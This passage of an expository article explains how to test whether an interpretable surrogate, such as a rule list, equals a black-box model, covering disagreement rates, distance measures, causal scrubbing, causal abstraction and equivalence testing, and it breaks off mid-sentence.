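# Null and alternative hypotheses for testing whether an interpretable surrogate equals a black-box model

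## The model, its surrogate and the parts of a hypothesis test

In machine learning, a surrogate model is a simple function that people use to explain a complicated one, known as a black-box model. The black-box model may be too intricate for anyone to follow, as a large neural network is, or its owner may keep it secret. The surrogate is readable, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules or a formula with a few terms. Anyone who relies on the surrogate needs to know whether the two are the same function, or near enough. Running both on a sample of inputs gives evidence, and a statistical hypothesis test uses it to reach a conclusion with a limited risk of error. The possible conclusions depend on which claim the test starts from.

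Suppose a bank decides on loan applications with a black-box model, f. An application goes in with a few dozen facts about the applicant, and "approve" or "decline" comes out. The bank tells its customers and its regulator that f amounts to the following list, g:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, decline.
2. Otherwise, if debt repayments take more than 40% of income, decline.
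3. Otherwise, if the applicant has been in the current job for less than six months, decline.

Everyone else gets the loan. Real rule lists can be this short. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) prints one with three rules about age, sex and past offences. It predicts arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use and that has more than 130 factors. Her list is a replacement for COMPAS, and an algorithm fitted it to records of actual arrests, but the bank's list is meant to reproduce f's decisions, whether or not they are good.

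A query is one application on which somebody runs both f and g. Queries come from a query distribution P, for instance the applications that reach the bank in a normal year. The disagreement rate d is the probability that f and g part ways on a query X drawn from P:

d = Pr( f(X) ≠ g(X) )

For yes-or-no outputs, fidelity is 1 − d. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives this definition and also an empirical one, the share of a particular set of examples on which the two models agree. Since d is unknown, people run n queries, count k disagreements and report the empirical value, 1 − k/n. Fidelity uses the same measures as accuracy, but *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that the black box's output replaces the true answer. If f wrongly declines a reliable customer, a g with perfect fidelity also declines that customer.

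### How researchers report fidelity now

Most papers on surrogates report only a fidelity score. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that score a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the black box's, using measures such as accuracy, mean squared error and correlation. *ReasonX* (2026) is a typical recent case. It uses a decision tree three levels deep to approximate a boosted-tree model, with a fidelity of 0.921 on held-out data. The tree and the model therefore disagree on about 8% of those cases, and readers must judge for themselves whether that is a lot.

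Liu and Yang (2026) give a much fuller example, from medicine, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They tested whether a language model could work out what a clinical prediction model computes just by sending it patient data and reading the predictions. Using data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries, they trained four kinds of model on the earlier patients for each of two outcomes (death within six months, and death or dependency at six months). To these eight models they added 24 copies with one planted flaw each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times each, without seeing their weights. Its only tool ran code in which predict(X) returned the model's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted risk p, for any patients it made up.

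Each audit had to produce a surrogate formula that adds linear terms, terms that apply only above a cut-off, and products of two inputs. For comparison, an analyst's 42-term surrogate was fitted to each model's log-odds by ordinary least squares. Liu and Yang scored both surrogates on the later patients, whose data had not been used to build either one. R² is the share of the variation in the model's log-odds that the surrogate reproduces.

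| Audited models | R², language model | R², analyst | Mean absolute difference in log-odds, language model | Mean absolute difference in log-odds, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
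| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

A difference of 0.126 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.13. For a patient whose predicted risk is 50%, it changes the risk by roughly three percentage points. The language model's surrogates were closer than the analyst's for every kind of model, but they were long, with a median of 128 terms. Liu and Yang concede that no clinician would understand one at a glance.

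Liu and Yang did not test whether any given surrogate is the same function as the model it describes. They required in advance that the mean R² reach 0.95 and be no more than 0.02 below the analyst's. Both criteria were met, and the language model was 0.017 ahead of the analyst (95% interval 0.016 to 0.018). But these criteria concern a method's average quality over 32 models and how it compares with another method.

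The averages can't fill that gap. One kind of planted flaw lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for a subgroup that made up between 6% and 13% of the training patients. Imagine a surrogate that matched such a model exactly on everyone else and missed the flaw altogether. Its mean absolute difference over those patients would be only 0.06 to 0.13, about as good as the audit's overall average or better, even though it was badly wrong about one patient in ten. (The language model did in fact report this kind of flaw in all 24 runs where it was present.)

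*Unifying VXAI* counts 15 works that use significance tests to check whether an explanation differs from a random or naïve one. Those works deal with importance scores for input features or with human-readable concepts, and the review mentions surrogates only as a possible extension. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, treats every explanation as a surrogate estimated from limited data and argues that each should come with a measure of uncertainty and a test against an explicit null hypothesis.

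### What a test consists of

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the theory that most tests still follow. They looked for a rule of behaviour that would keep the people who follow it from being wrong too often in the long run, and gave up on learning from a test whether any single hypothesis is true.

An experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher made famous has all the parts of a hypothesis test. A woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. She tasted eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and had to pick out the four with milk first. The null hypothesis, H0, is the claim that the experimenter assumes until the data count strongly enough against it, here that she is guessing. The alternative hypothesis, HA, is the claim that the experimenter accepts on rejecting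 H0, here that she can tell the difference at least some of the time. The test statistic is the number that summarises the data, here how many of her four picks are right.

There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, and only one is entirely correct. A guesser therefore gets all four with probability 1/70, or 0.014, and at least three with probability 17/70, or 0.24. These are the p-values for getting four and three cups right. A p-value is the probability, if H0 is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. The level α, often 0.05, is the risk of wrongly rejecting H0 that the experimenter accepts, and the experimenter must fix it before the data come in. The rejection region is the set of results that lead to rejecting H0. With α at 0.05, it contains only four out of four.

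Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation assumes much more than H0, for example that the sampling was random and that nobody picked this result for presentation because its p-value was small. In the loan example, the applications have to be random draws from P, and they can't be the ones used to build g.

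*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses these parts to test explanations of language models. For the bank's f and g, the obvious statistic is k, the number of disagreements in n queries. The rejection region contains either the large or the small values of k, depending on H0.

A test can go wrong in two ways. Rejecting a true H0 is a Type I error, and α caps its probability. Failing to reject a false H0 is a Type II error. A test's power against a particular alternative is the probability of rejecting H0 when that alternative is true. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between the two errors to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict, where the answer depends on whether it is worse to punish the innocent or to free the guilty. They left the investigator to decide how to balance the errors. The bank has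 a similar choice, because wrongly concluding that g matches f would lead it to give some declined applicants a false reason, while wrongly concluding that they differ would lead it to discard a good explanation.

### Why a failure to reject proves little

The experimenter sets the Type I error rate, α, directly, and it holds however small the experiment is. The Type II error rate depends on how much data there is and on how far the truth is from H0, which nobody knows. Suppose a tea-taster with real but imperfect skill mixes up one pair of cups. She gets three out of four right, p is 0.24, and we don't reject H0. This doesn't show that she was guessing, because a test with eight cups had little chance of detecting a skill like hers.

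Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a p-value is calculated as if H0 were true, so it can't also measure how likely H0 is to be true. A high p-value means the data would be unsurprising under H0, but they may be just as unsurprising under many other hypotheses. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call such a result an absence of evidence for a difference rather than evidence that there is none.

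Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles that mentioned a nonsignificant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles wrongly treat the finding as a sign that there is no effect. Some teams in large replication projects have made the same mistake by counting a second nonsignificant result as a successful replication of the first. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that almost anyone can achieve this kind of success with a small enough sample.

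High power makes a failure to reject H0 more informative, but it does not guarantee that the data support H0. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains that, in Neyman and Pearson's framework, a researcher who fails to reject H0 in a well-powered study may act as if H0 were true, knowing that this could be a mistake in any single case. Greenland and colleagues object to the further claim that the data support H0. Suppose a two-sided test at α = 0.05 has 90% power against an effect 3.24 standard errors from zero, and the estimate is 1.9 standard errors from zero. The p-value for zero is 0.057, so the test does not reject H0. But the p-value for an effect of 3.24 standard errors is 0.18, so the data fit that alternative better than the null.

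A test can fail to reject H0 without providing any evidence for it, whereas accepting HA requires evidence from the data. Someone who wants to show that g equals f should therefore not expect to use the same test as someone who wants to show that they differ.

### What is different when the subject is a function

Statisticians developed these methods for fields where data are expensive and noisy. A trial has to recruit each patient, and two patients with the same record can fare differently. Data from a black-box model are cheaper and less noisy. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, generates 50,000 artificial inputs to measure how closely a surrogate follows its model near a given input. Some commercial services charge for each prediction, but testers can usually make as many queries as they want, so they can avoid having a sample too small to detect a difference.

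Many models also have no noise. The bank's f always returns the same decision for the same application, so the only randomness in the comparison comes from drawing the applications. (A language model that samples its answers can return different answers to the same input.) Because f has no noise, one application that f approves and g declines proves that they are different functions, without a p-value. Neyman and Pearson give a similar example in a footnote, where drawing one black ball from a bag settles whether the bag contains any. Agreement proves that f and g are equal only if the queries cover every possible input.

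Exact equality is also a more serious possibility here than in most sciences, because two computer programs can compute exactly the same thing. By contrast, Murphy and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey's view that the effects of any two treatments always differ in some decimal place. Here, the bank's secret model might be just a short rule list. Rudin suspects from the documentation of COMPAS that it would count as interpretable if it weren't proprietary. She also thinks an explanation can be perfect only if g matches f completely, in which case nobody would need f.

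Three claims are candidates for the place of H0 in a test of the bank's list:

- Equality: f and g give the same decision on every application that P can produce, so d = 0, and the alternative is d > 0.
- A difference that matters: f and g disagree at a rate of at least ε, a margin fixed before the test, so d ≥ ε, and the alternative is d < ε.
- No better than random: g matches f no more closely than surrogates put together at random do, and the alternative is that it matches f more closely than nearly all of them.

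## What it means for the surrogate to equal or differ from the model

All three claims compare f with g, but "the same" can mean several things in such a comparison. These are the main ones, from strongest to weakest:

1. Same internal computation: f and g go through the same steps to get from input to output.
2. Same output on every possible input.
3. Same output with probability 1 under P, which means d = 0.
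4. Average distance between the outputs, under P, below a margin ε.
5. Same average loss: f and g predict the truth equally well on average.

Each meaning of equality implies the next weaker one, except that when outputs are within ε of each other, the average losses are generally close rather than equal. None of the implications holds in reverse, so evidence for a weaker kind of equality does not establish a stronger one.

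### Same outputs, or nearly the same

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a post about testing explanations of neural networks, uses two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, to distinguish equal outputs from equal steps. Both return the same sorted list for every input, so they are extensionally equivalent. They aren't intensionally equivalent, because Mergesort sorts the two halves of a list and then merges them, while Quicksort first separates the small items from the large ones. The bank's claim about its list of three rules is extensional, so it can be true even if nothing inside f looks like those rules.

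Agreement on every possible input is a stronger claim than agreement with probability 1 under P. Suppose each application contains two records of missed payments, one from the bank and one from a credit bureau, and that f reads the bank's record while g reads the bureau's. If the two records match for every real applicant, f and g always make the same decision and d = 0. But f and g may disagree on a made-up application in which the records conflict. The difference starts to matter if the bureau changes how it records late payments, because that also changes P. When discussing behaviour outside the test data, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

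When exact equality is too much to ask, people measure a distance between f and g. These are the usual choices, where E stands for the average over queries X drawn from P:

- Disagreement rate: d = Pr( f(X) ≠ g(X) )
- L1 distance: E| f(X) − g(X) |
- L2 distance: √( E[ (f(X) − g(X))² ] )
- Maximum distance: the largest value of | f(x) − g(x) | over all inputs x
- KL divergence: E[ Σ f(y|X) · log( f(y|X) / g(y|X) ) ], where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y

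KL divergence compares models that output probabilities, where f(y|x) is the probability that f assigns to outcome y on input x. It also suits a model whose output is random, for which "the same output" has to mean the same probability for each possible output.

The choice among these distances matters. Suppose f and g both output the probability that an applicant will repay, and the bank approves anyone at 0.5 or above. In one case, g matches f except on 1% of applicants, to whom f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.4. In another, f gives every applicant 0.51 and g gives them all 0.49.

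| Distance | Large error on 1% of applicants | Small error on all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate (approve or decline) | 0.01 | 1 |
| L1 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| L2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence (natural log) | 0.0055 | 0.0008 |

A bank that required an L1 distance below 0.03 would accept both surrogates, including the one that reverses every decision. That surrogate is also closer to the model than the other by L2, maximum distance and KL divergence. L1 never exceeds L2, and L2 never exceeds the maximum, so a margin of a given size is strictest when it applies to the maximum. However, a sample can't give an upper bound on the maximum without further assumptions, since it may not include the worst input.

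KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping f and g in the case of the 1% error changes it from 0.0055 to 0.0075. It is also infinite if g gives probability 0 to an outcome to which f gives positive probability. This happens when a rule list outputs only "decline" and f gives approval some chance, so KL divergence only makes sense for surrogates that output probabilities.

### Same average loss

A loss measures how wrong an output is compared with the truth, for instance 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an incorrect one. Two models with the same average loss are equally good at the task, but they can be very different functions. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which the input is two bits and the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The model f returns the first bit, and g returns the second.

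| Input | Correct answer | Output of f | Output of g | Loss of f | Loss of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On inputs 01 and 10, f has losses of 1 and 0, while g has losses of 0 and 1. Their total losses are equal, but f and g disagree on both inputs.

The same thing can happen with accurate models. Two yes-or-no models disagree on an input exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If each is 90% accurate and their mistakes never coincide, they disagree on 20% of inputs. So the similar accuracy of Rudin's rule list and COMPAS doesn't show that COMPAS follows those rules, and Rudin didn't claim that it did.

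The blog post *interpretability science* gives a more extreme case, in which an original model has losses of 0.4 and −0.2 on two inputs and an altered model has losses of −2.9 and 3.1 (some loss functions can be negative). Both pairs add up to 0.2, so the difference in total loss is zero. The post recommends squaring the difference in loss on each input before adding, which gives 21.78 here. But its formal hypotheses are still about total loss, with equal totals as the alternative, so rejecting the null would show only that the two models perform equally well.

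Squaring the differences in loss is enough to detect disagreement on yes-or-no outputs, because two models with the same loss on an input must have given the same answer. Numerical predictions can differ and still have the same loss. If the true value is 10, for example, predictions of 8 and 12 have the same squared error. Comparing f(x) with g(x) directly avoids this problem and doesn't require knowing the true value.

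Researchers nevertheless often compare a surrogate with its model by performance. Shi and colleagues, for example, count part of a network as equivalent to the whole if each outperforms the other about equally often.

### Causal scrubbing and the loss recovered

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, step by step, how a neural network computes its outputs. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) offers a general way to test their hypotheses. The method replaces a network's activations, which are the numbers its parts compute on the way to the output. It replaces them in every way that would be harmless if the hypothesis were true, then compares the network's average loss with and without the replacements. If the network performs worse with them, something in the hypothesis is wrong or missing.

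Take a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D answers yes if either check succeeds, and part C doesn't matter. In outline, the test goes like this:

1. Draw a random input, say (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activation with its activation on another input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4). Do the same for B with an input whose second number is above 3.
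3. Replace C's activation with its activation on any random input.
4. Let the rest of the network run on these replacements and record the loss.
5. Repeat many times and take the average.

The full algorithm works backwards from the output, so that it makes such replacements at every stage of the network at once. The result is usually a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model) × 100%

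L_model is the original network's average loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. *Causal scrubbing* cautions in its appendix that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and can be negative or exceed 100%. A score of 0% is also an easy baseline to beat, because shuffled answers produce a higher loss than a calibrated guess made with no information about the input. A hypothesis can therefore score well above 0% and still do worse than such a guess.

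Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. A claim about which parts mattered recovered 88% of the loss when combined with one more detailed claim, and 84% when combined with another. All three together recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail. In a small language model, a simple account of how the network continues repeated patterns recovered only 35%. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers let information flow along several more paths, for example by allowing the network to match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

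Causal scrubbing can detect some differences that a comparison of outputs would miss. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests 24 hypotheses about a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, one hypothesis for each possible order. All 24 give the same final sum. Swapping the two digits that the program adds first didn't affect the loss, since it leaves the intermediate sums unchanged, but the other swaps raised the loss because they gave the wrong intermediate sums.

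Its weakness is that the final comparison uses an average. In another example from the same post, a program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, then wrongly adds 2, so its mean absolute error is 2. To test the false hypothesis that the last entry doesn't matter, causal scrubbing replaces that entry at random. In a quarter of cases the replacement cancels the program's mistake and the error falls to 0, in another quarter the error rises to 4, and in the remaining half it stays at 2. The average is still 2. With an error of 6 for shuffled answers, the loss recovered is (6 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100%, although the scrubbed program's output differs from the original's half the time. The post recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs, which would have exposed the problem.

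A false hypothesis can even improve the score. In an example from the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a model has to name the last bit of a number's hash, which it cannot compute. In easy mode, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" scores 0 in both. The model guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, for an average of 0.25 points. Suppose a hypothesis falsely claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. Under that hypothesis, half the replacements for a hard-mode input are easy-mode inputs on which the model happens to guess the correct bit for the hard-mode input. This raises the average score to about 2.6.

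### The sine and cosine objection

A reader with the username eca raised the problem of averages in the comments on that appendix, and *All of eca's Comments + Replies* preserves part of the exchange. Suppose a network has learned sin(x) almost perfectly, and a researcher tests an explanation of it on unusual data where the correct answer is always 0. The explanation turns the network's output into cos(x). Over a full cycle, sin²(x) and cos²(x) both average ½, so the mean squared error is the same and the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. Yet the L2 distance between the two curves is 1, more than the 0.71 between sin(x) and a flat line at zero. eca proposed measuring how far the scrubbed output has moved from the original on each input.

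Lawrence Chan, one of the method's authors, replied that researchers can choose the measure of performance to suit their question. If they want to explain why the network matches sin(x), they should score it by its distance from sin(x). If they score it by its error on the labels, they are asking why it performs as well or as badly as it does, and cos(x) performs equally badly. eca answered that with a real black box nobody knows beforehand that the function is sin(x), whereas the original outputs are always available for comparison.

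Chan then argued that comparing outputs would not solve the problem either. Consider a network with three parts that computes

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

An explanation that mentions only a single sin(x) part matches the model's outputs perfectly, but it misses two parts that cancel each other. He granted that comparing outputs would let fewer false explanations through. His other objection was that researchers would have to explain noise. A network with random weights does nothing interesting, but its outputs still vary from input to input, and a surrogate would have to reproduce all that variation.

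If the question is whether g is the same function as f, I think eca's measure is clearly the right one.

Noise is part of the function a model computes, so a surrogate must reproduce it to equal the model. If a bank's model makes some arbitrary decisions, a surrogate that leaves them out gives the affected applicants a false reason for their outcomes. Chan's three-part network shows that even when a surrogate and a model have the same outputs, they may not compute them by the same steps.

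Buck Shlegeris, another of the method's authors, later wrote in the comments on the main post that explanations score badly on the measure because they are unimpressive. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network's internals beyond toy models, and he doubted that interpretability research would produce one.

### Same internal computation

A surrogate that literally performed the same internal computation as the model would do the same arithmetic in the same order, and no readable surrogate for a large network could do that. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Roughly, each step of the algorithm has to correspond to some part of the network, and changing the step has to have the same effect as changing that part.

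*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts this kind of equality and equality of outputs into one framework. A researcher has to specify three things:

- a distribution μ over queries, where a query can be an ordinary run of the model or an intervention, such as forcing one of its parts to a chosen value;
- a class of surrogates that would count as explanations, such as short rule lists or circuits;
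- a discrepancy D, which measures how far a surrogate's answer to a query is from the model's.

The risk of a surrogate e is its average discrepancy:

L(e) = E[ D( model's answer to q, e's answer to q ) ], with q drawn from μ

For the bank's list, let the queries be applications drawn from P, and let D be 0 when the decisions match and 1 when they don't. The risk is then the disagreement rate d. If even the best surrogate in the class has a high risk, no explanation of that form equals the model. If several surrogates tie for the lowest risk, the problem is not identifiable, meaning the researcher can't single out one explanation by running more of these queries.

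In a very small example from the paper, an input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B, so Y always equals X. The candidate explanations are circuits that keep neither part, only A, only B, or both. Any part a circuit leaves out is stuck at 0, and forcing its value has no effect on the circuit's output. The table gives the probability that each circuit's output differs from the model's.

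| Parts kept | Ordinary run | A forced to 0 | A forced to 1 | B forced to 0 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | p | p | 1 | p | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | p | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| Only B | 0 | 0 | 1 − p | p | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary runs, the "only A" circuit, the "only B" circuit and the full circuit all match the model perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because "only A" and "only B" are equally small and A and B play identical roles in the model. Interventions distinguish the full circuit from the other two. For example, with A forced to 1, the model outputs 1 whatever X is, but the "only B" circuit still outputs X and is wrong whenever X is 0. If all five kinds of query are equally common, each one-part circuit has a risk of 0.2 and the full circuit has a risk of 0.

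Adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. Which queries to add is obvious in this example, but finding the right interventions is an open problem in a large network, where a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts.

### When two models share an interpretation

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compares the internal workings of two models without first describing either. The paper calls a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes how the network works. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They are approximately equivalent if the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations is below ε, which means that every implementation in either set is less than ε away from some implementation in the other.

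Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with an algorithm called Congruity. It makes variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task, then checks whether the model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, the variant and the other model should each be closer about half the time, and the score is near 1. If a model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

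They tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so any two of them could disagree on at most 8% of inputs. Yet congruity averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, compared with 0.43 between different sorting solutions. They also tested language models on completing sentences with the right name. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits for the task.

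Sun and Toneva's null hypothesis is that the two models do not share an interpretation, so concluding that the models do share one requires positive evidence. Their method needs the internal representations of both models. To use it on a rule list, someone would first have to write the list as a network, and a customer who can only submit applications to the bank couldn't use it.

### Faithfulness criteria that disagree

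Many explanations are not complete functions. They pick out the input features that mattered most for one decision, and researchers have several criteria for how faithful such an explanation is. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three common criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

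- Infidelity uses the importance scores to predict how the model's output will change when the input changes, and averages the squared error of those predictions. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop in the model's output when only the most important features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when the most important features are taken away. Higher is better.

Their proof uses a model with four features and an output of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, each a list of four importance scores, and count the top two features as the most important.

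| Importance scores | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one criterion. The scores (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predict the effect of removing any single feature, but they rank last on the other two criteria because the features interact. For example, the first two features alone produce an output of only 1.

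In the United States, a creditor that turns down an application has to give the applicant its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that one US bank proposed for choosing those reasons, and find that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. A complete surrogate such as the three-rule list avoids part of this difficulty because it gives a decision for every application, and anyone with access to f can check that decision directly. The tester still has to choose P and a distance.

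## Taking equality as the null hypothesis

Suppose the tester has chosen a query distribution P and measures distance by the disagreement rate d. Most significance tests take "no difference" as the null hypothesis, which here means testing d = 0 against d > 0.

If H0 is true, the number of disagreements k is zero in every sample. A single disagreement therefore has a p-value of 0, and a tester who rejects H0 whenever k is at least 1 never makes a Type I error, so there is no need to choose α. In practice, the tester searches for a counterexample by sending applications to both f and g until they return different decisions for the same application or the budget runs out.

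All the risk lies in Type II errors. If the true disagreement rate is d, then n independent queries all agree with probability (1 − d)^n. For the bank's list of three rules, this is the probability that the list passes the test even though it differs from f:

| True disagreement rate | 50 queries | 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
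| 1% | 0.61 | 0.05 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.37 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.01% | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A list that disagrees with the black box on one applicant in a hundred has a 61% chance of matching it on all of 50 queries, but only a 5% chance of matching it on all of 300. A list that disagrees on one in a thousand will almost surely be rejected after 10,000 queries, although it disagrees a tenth as often as the list that usually passes with 50. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/d queries to have a 95% chance of detecting a disagreement rate of d.

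The test is even stricter for numerical outputs. A fitted formula hardly ever equals a model's log-odds exactly, so nearly all the surrogate formulas in Liu and Yang's stroke audit would fail on the first patient.

### Too few queries or too many

Forestry researchers encountered this problem when they checked growth models against field measurements. Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, point out that the usual null hypothesis is that the model is acceptable, so a test with low power is more likely to validate the model. Robinson, Duursma and Marshall (2005), in *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation*, add that a larger sample should make a good model easier to validate, but with the usual null it makes validation harder because differences become easier to detect. They call the usual tests "splitting" tests and recommend "lumping"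 tests, which reverse the hypotheses.

Anyone who can choose the number of queries can therefore largely determine the result. Without cheating, a bank that wants its list to pass can stop at 50 applications, and a critic who wants it to fail can run 10,000. Foresters seldom have too much data, but a black-box model is often easy to query many times, so the test is more likely to err here by rejecting good surrogates.

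The same fault appears wherever samples are large. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) notes that, with large administrative datasets, a test of equality flags a pricing model as unfair for any gap between groups, even one within the regulator's tolerance, while with small datasets it misses real gaps. *NOLLI* (2026), which introduces a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, compares each language model's results in the two languages using McNemar's test. This test takes paired right-or-wrong results and checks whether the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. With 900 pairs of puzzles per model, it rejected equality for four of the twelve models, although all four gaps were at most 4.8 percentage points, within the paper's chosen tolerance of 10.

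McNemar's test can also miss large differences, because its null is equal accuracy rather than equal answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it. In 145 of them, the two had the same accuracy, so McNemar's test would give a p-value of 1. But in 128 of those 145, the two models got different questions right, so comparing their answers to individual questions would have refuted f = g.

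### A null that is usually false before the test begins

For most surrogates, a test of equality is uninformative because its result isn't in doubt. Rudin writes that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". She also thinks a high agreement score is little reason to trust them. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has no reason to trust any particular one.

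She rules out a perfect surrogate because it would make f redundant, but that doesn't prove that no such surrogate exists. A large network trained on a simple task might compute exactly what a short rule computes, only in a more complicated way, and nobody would know until somebody found the rule. But she is almost certainly right about an intricate model fitted to messy data. The bank's list uses three facts out of a few dozen, so it can equal f only if the other facts never change a decision.

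A related null has the same weakness. To find out which input features a model relies on, researchers can borrow a test of conditional independence. Its null says that feature X_j carries no information about the outcome Y once all the other features are known. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, explain what goes wrong when the model's output replaces Y. In a neural network every input feeds into the output, so any change to X_j alters the output at least slightly. The null "will always be false", and with enough data every feature counts as important. (This applies to numerical outputs. The bank's approve-or-decline decision usually survives a small change in income.)

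They replaced it with a null that can be true: the model's output is no more extreme than it would typically be if the feature had some other plausible value. For one applicant, the test goes like this:

1. Record the output of f, say a 0.90 probability of repaying.
2. Replace the feature of interest, say time in the current job, with a value drawn from a distribution that fits the rest of the application, and run f again.
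3. Do this K times and count the outputs that are at least as high as the original.
4. Calculate p = (1 + count)/(K + 1). If 3 of 99 replacements give 0.90 or more, p is 4/100, or 0.04.

Anyone testing many features this way also has to limit the share of false discoveries among those declared important, and Burns and colleagues use a standard correction to do so. They illustrate a faster version of the test, with a single replacement per feature, on a photograph of two impalas. Replacing the animal on the right sharply lowered the model's probability for "impala", while replacing the one on the left barely changed it. The test selected only the animal on the right, whereas both would have counted as important under the independence null.

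That test concerns feature importance, not whether a surrogate equals a model. But the same reasoning applies to surrogates. If everyone knows beforehand that H0 is false, rejecting it only shows that the sample was large enough to detect the difference.

### Zero variance when the functions are equal

The usual formulas also fail when the two models are exactly equal. A common test divides the average difference between two models by its standard error and compares the ratio with a normal distribution. If f equals g, every difference is 0 and so is the standard error, which makes the ratio 0/0. The formulas can also fail when f and g differ. After 300 queries without a disagreement, the textbook 95% interval for d is 0 ± 1.96 × √(0 × 1/300). This interval runs from 0 to 0, which implies that f and g never disagree, but a list with a disagreement rate of 1% produces the same result about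 one time in twenty.

Statisticians call this degeneracy. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Zipper*, study it in tests of whether a restricted model predicts as well as a fuller one. In their simplest example there are no input features, and the data are values of Y with an unknown mean μ. The restricted model always predicts 0, and the fuller model predicts the mean of the training data. With squared error, the best possible fuller model beats the restricted one by

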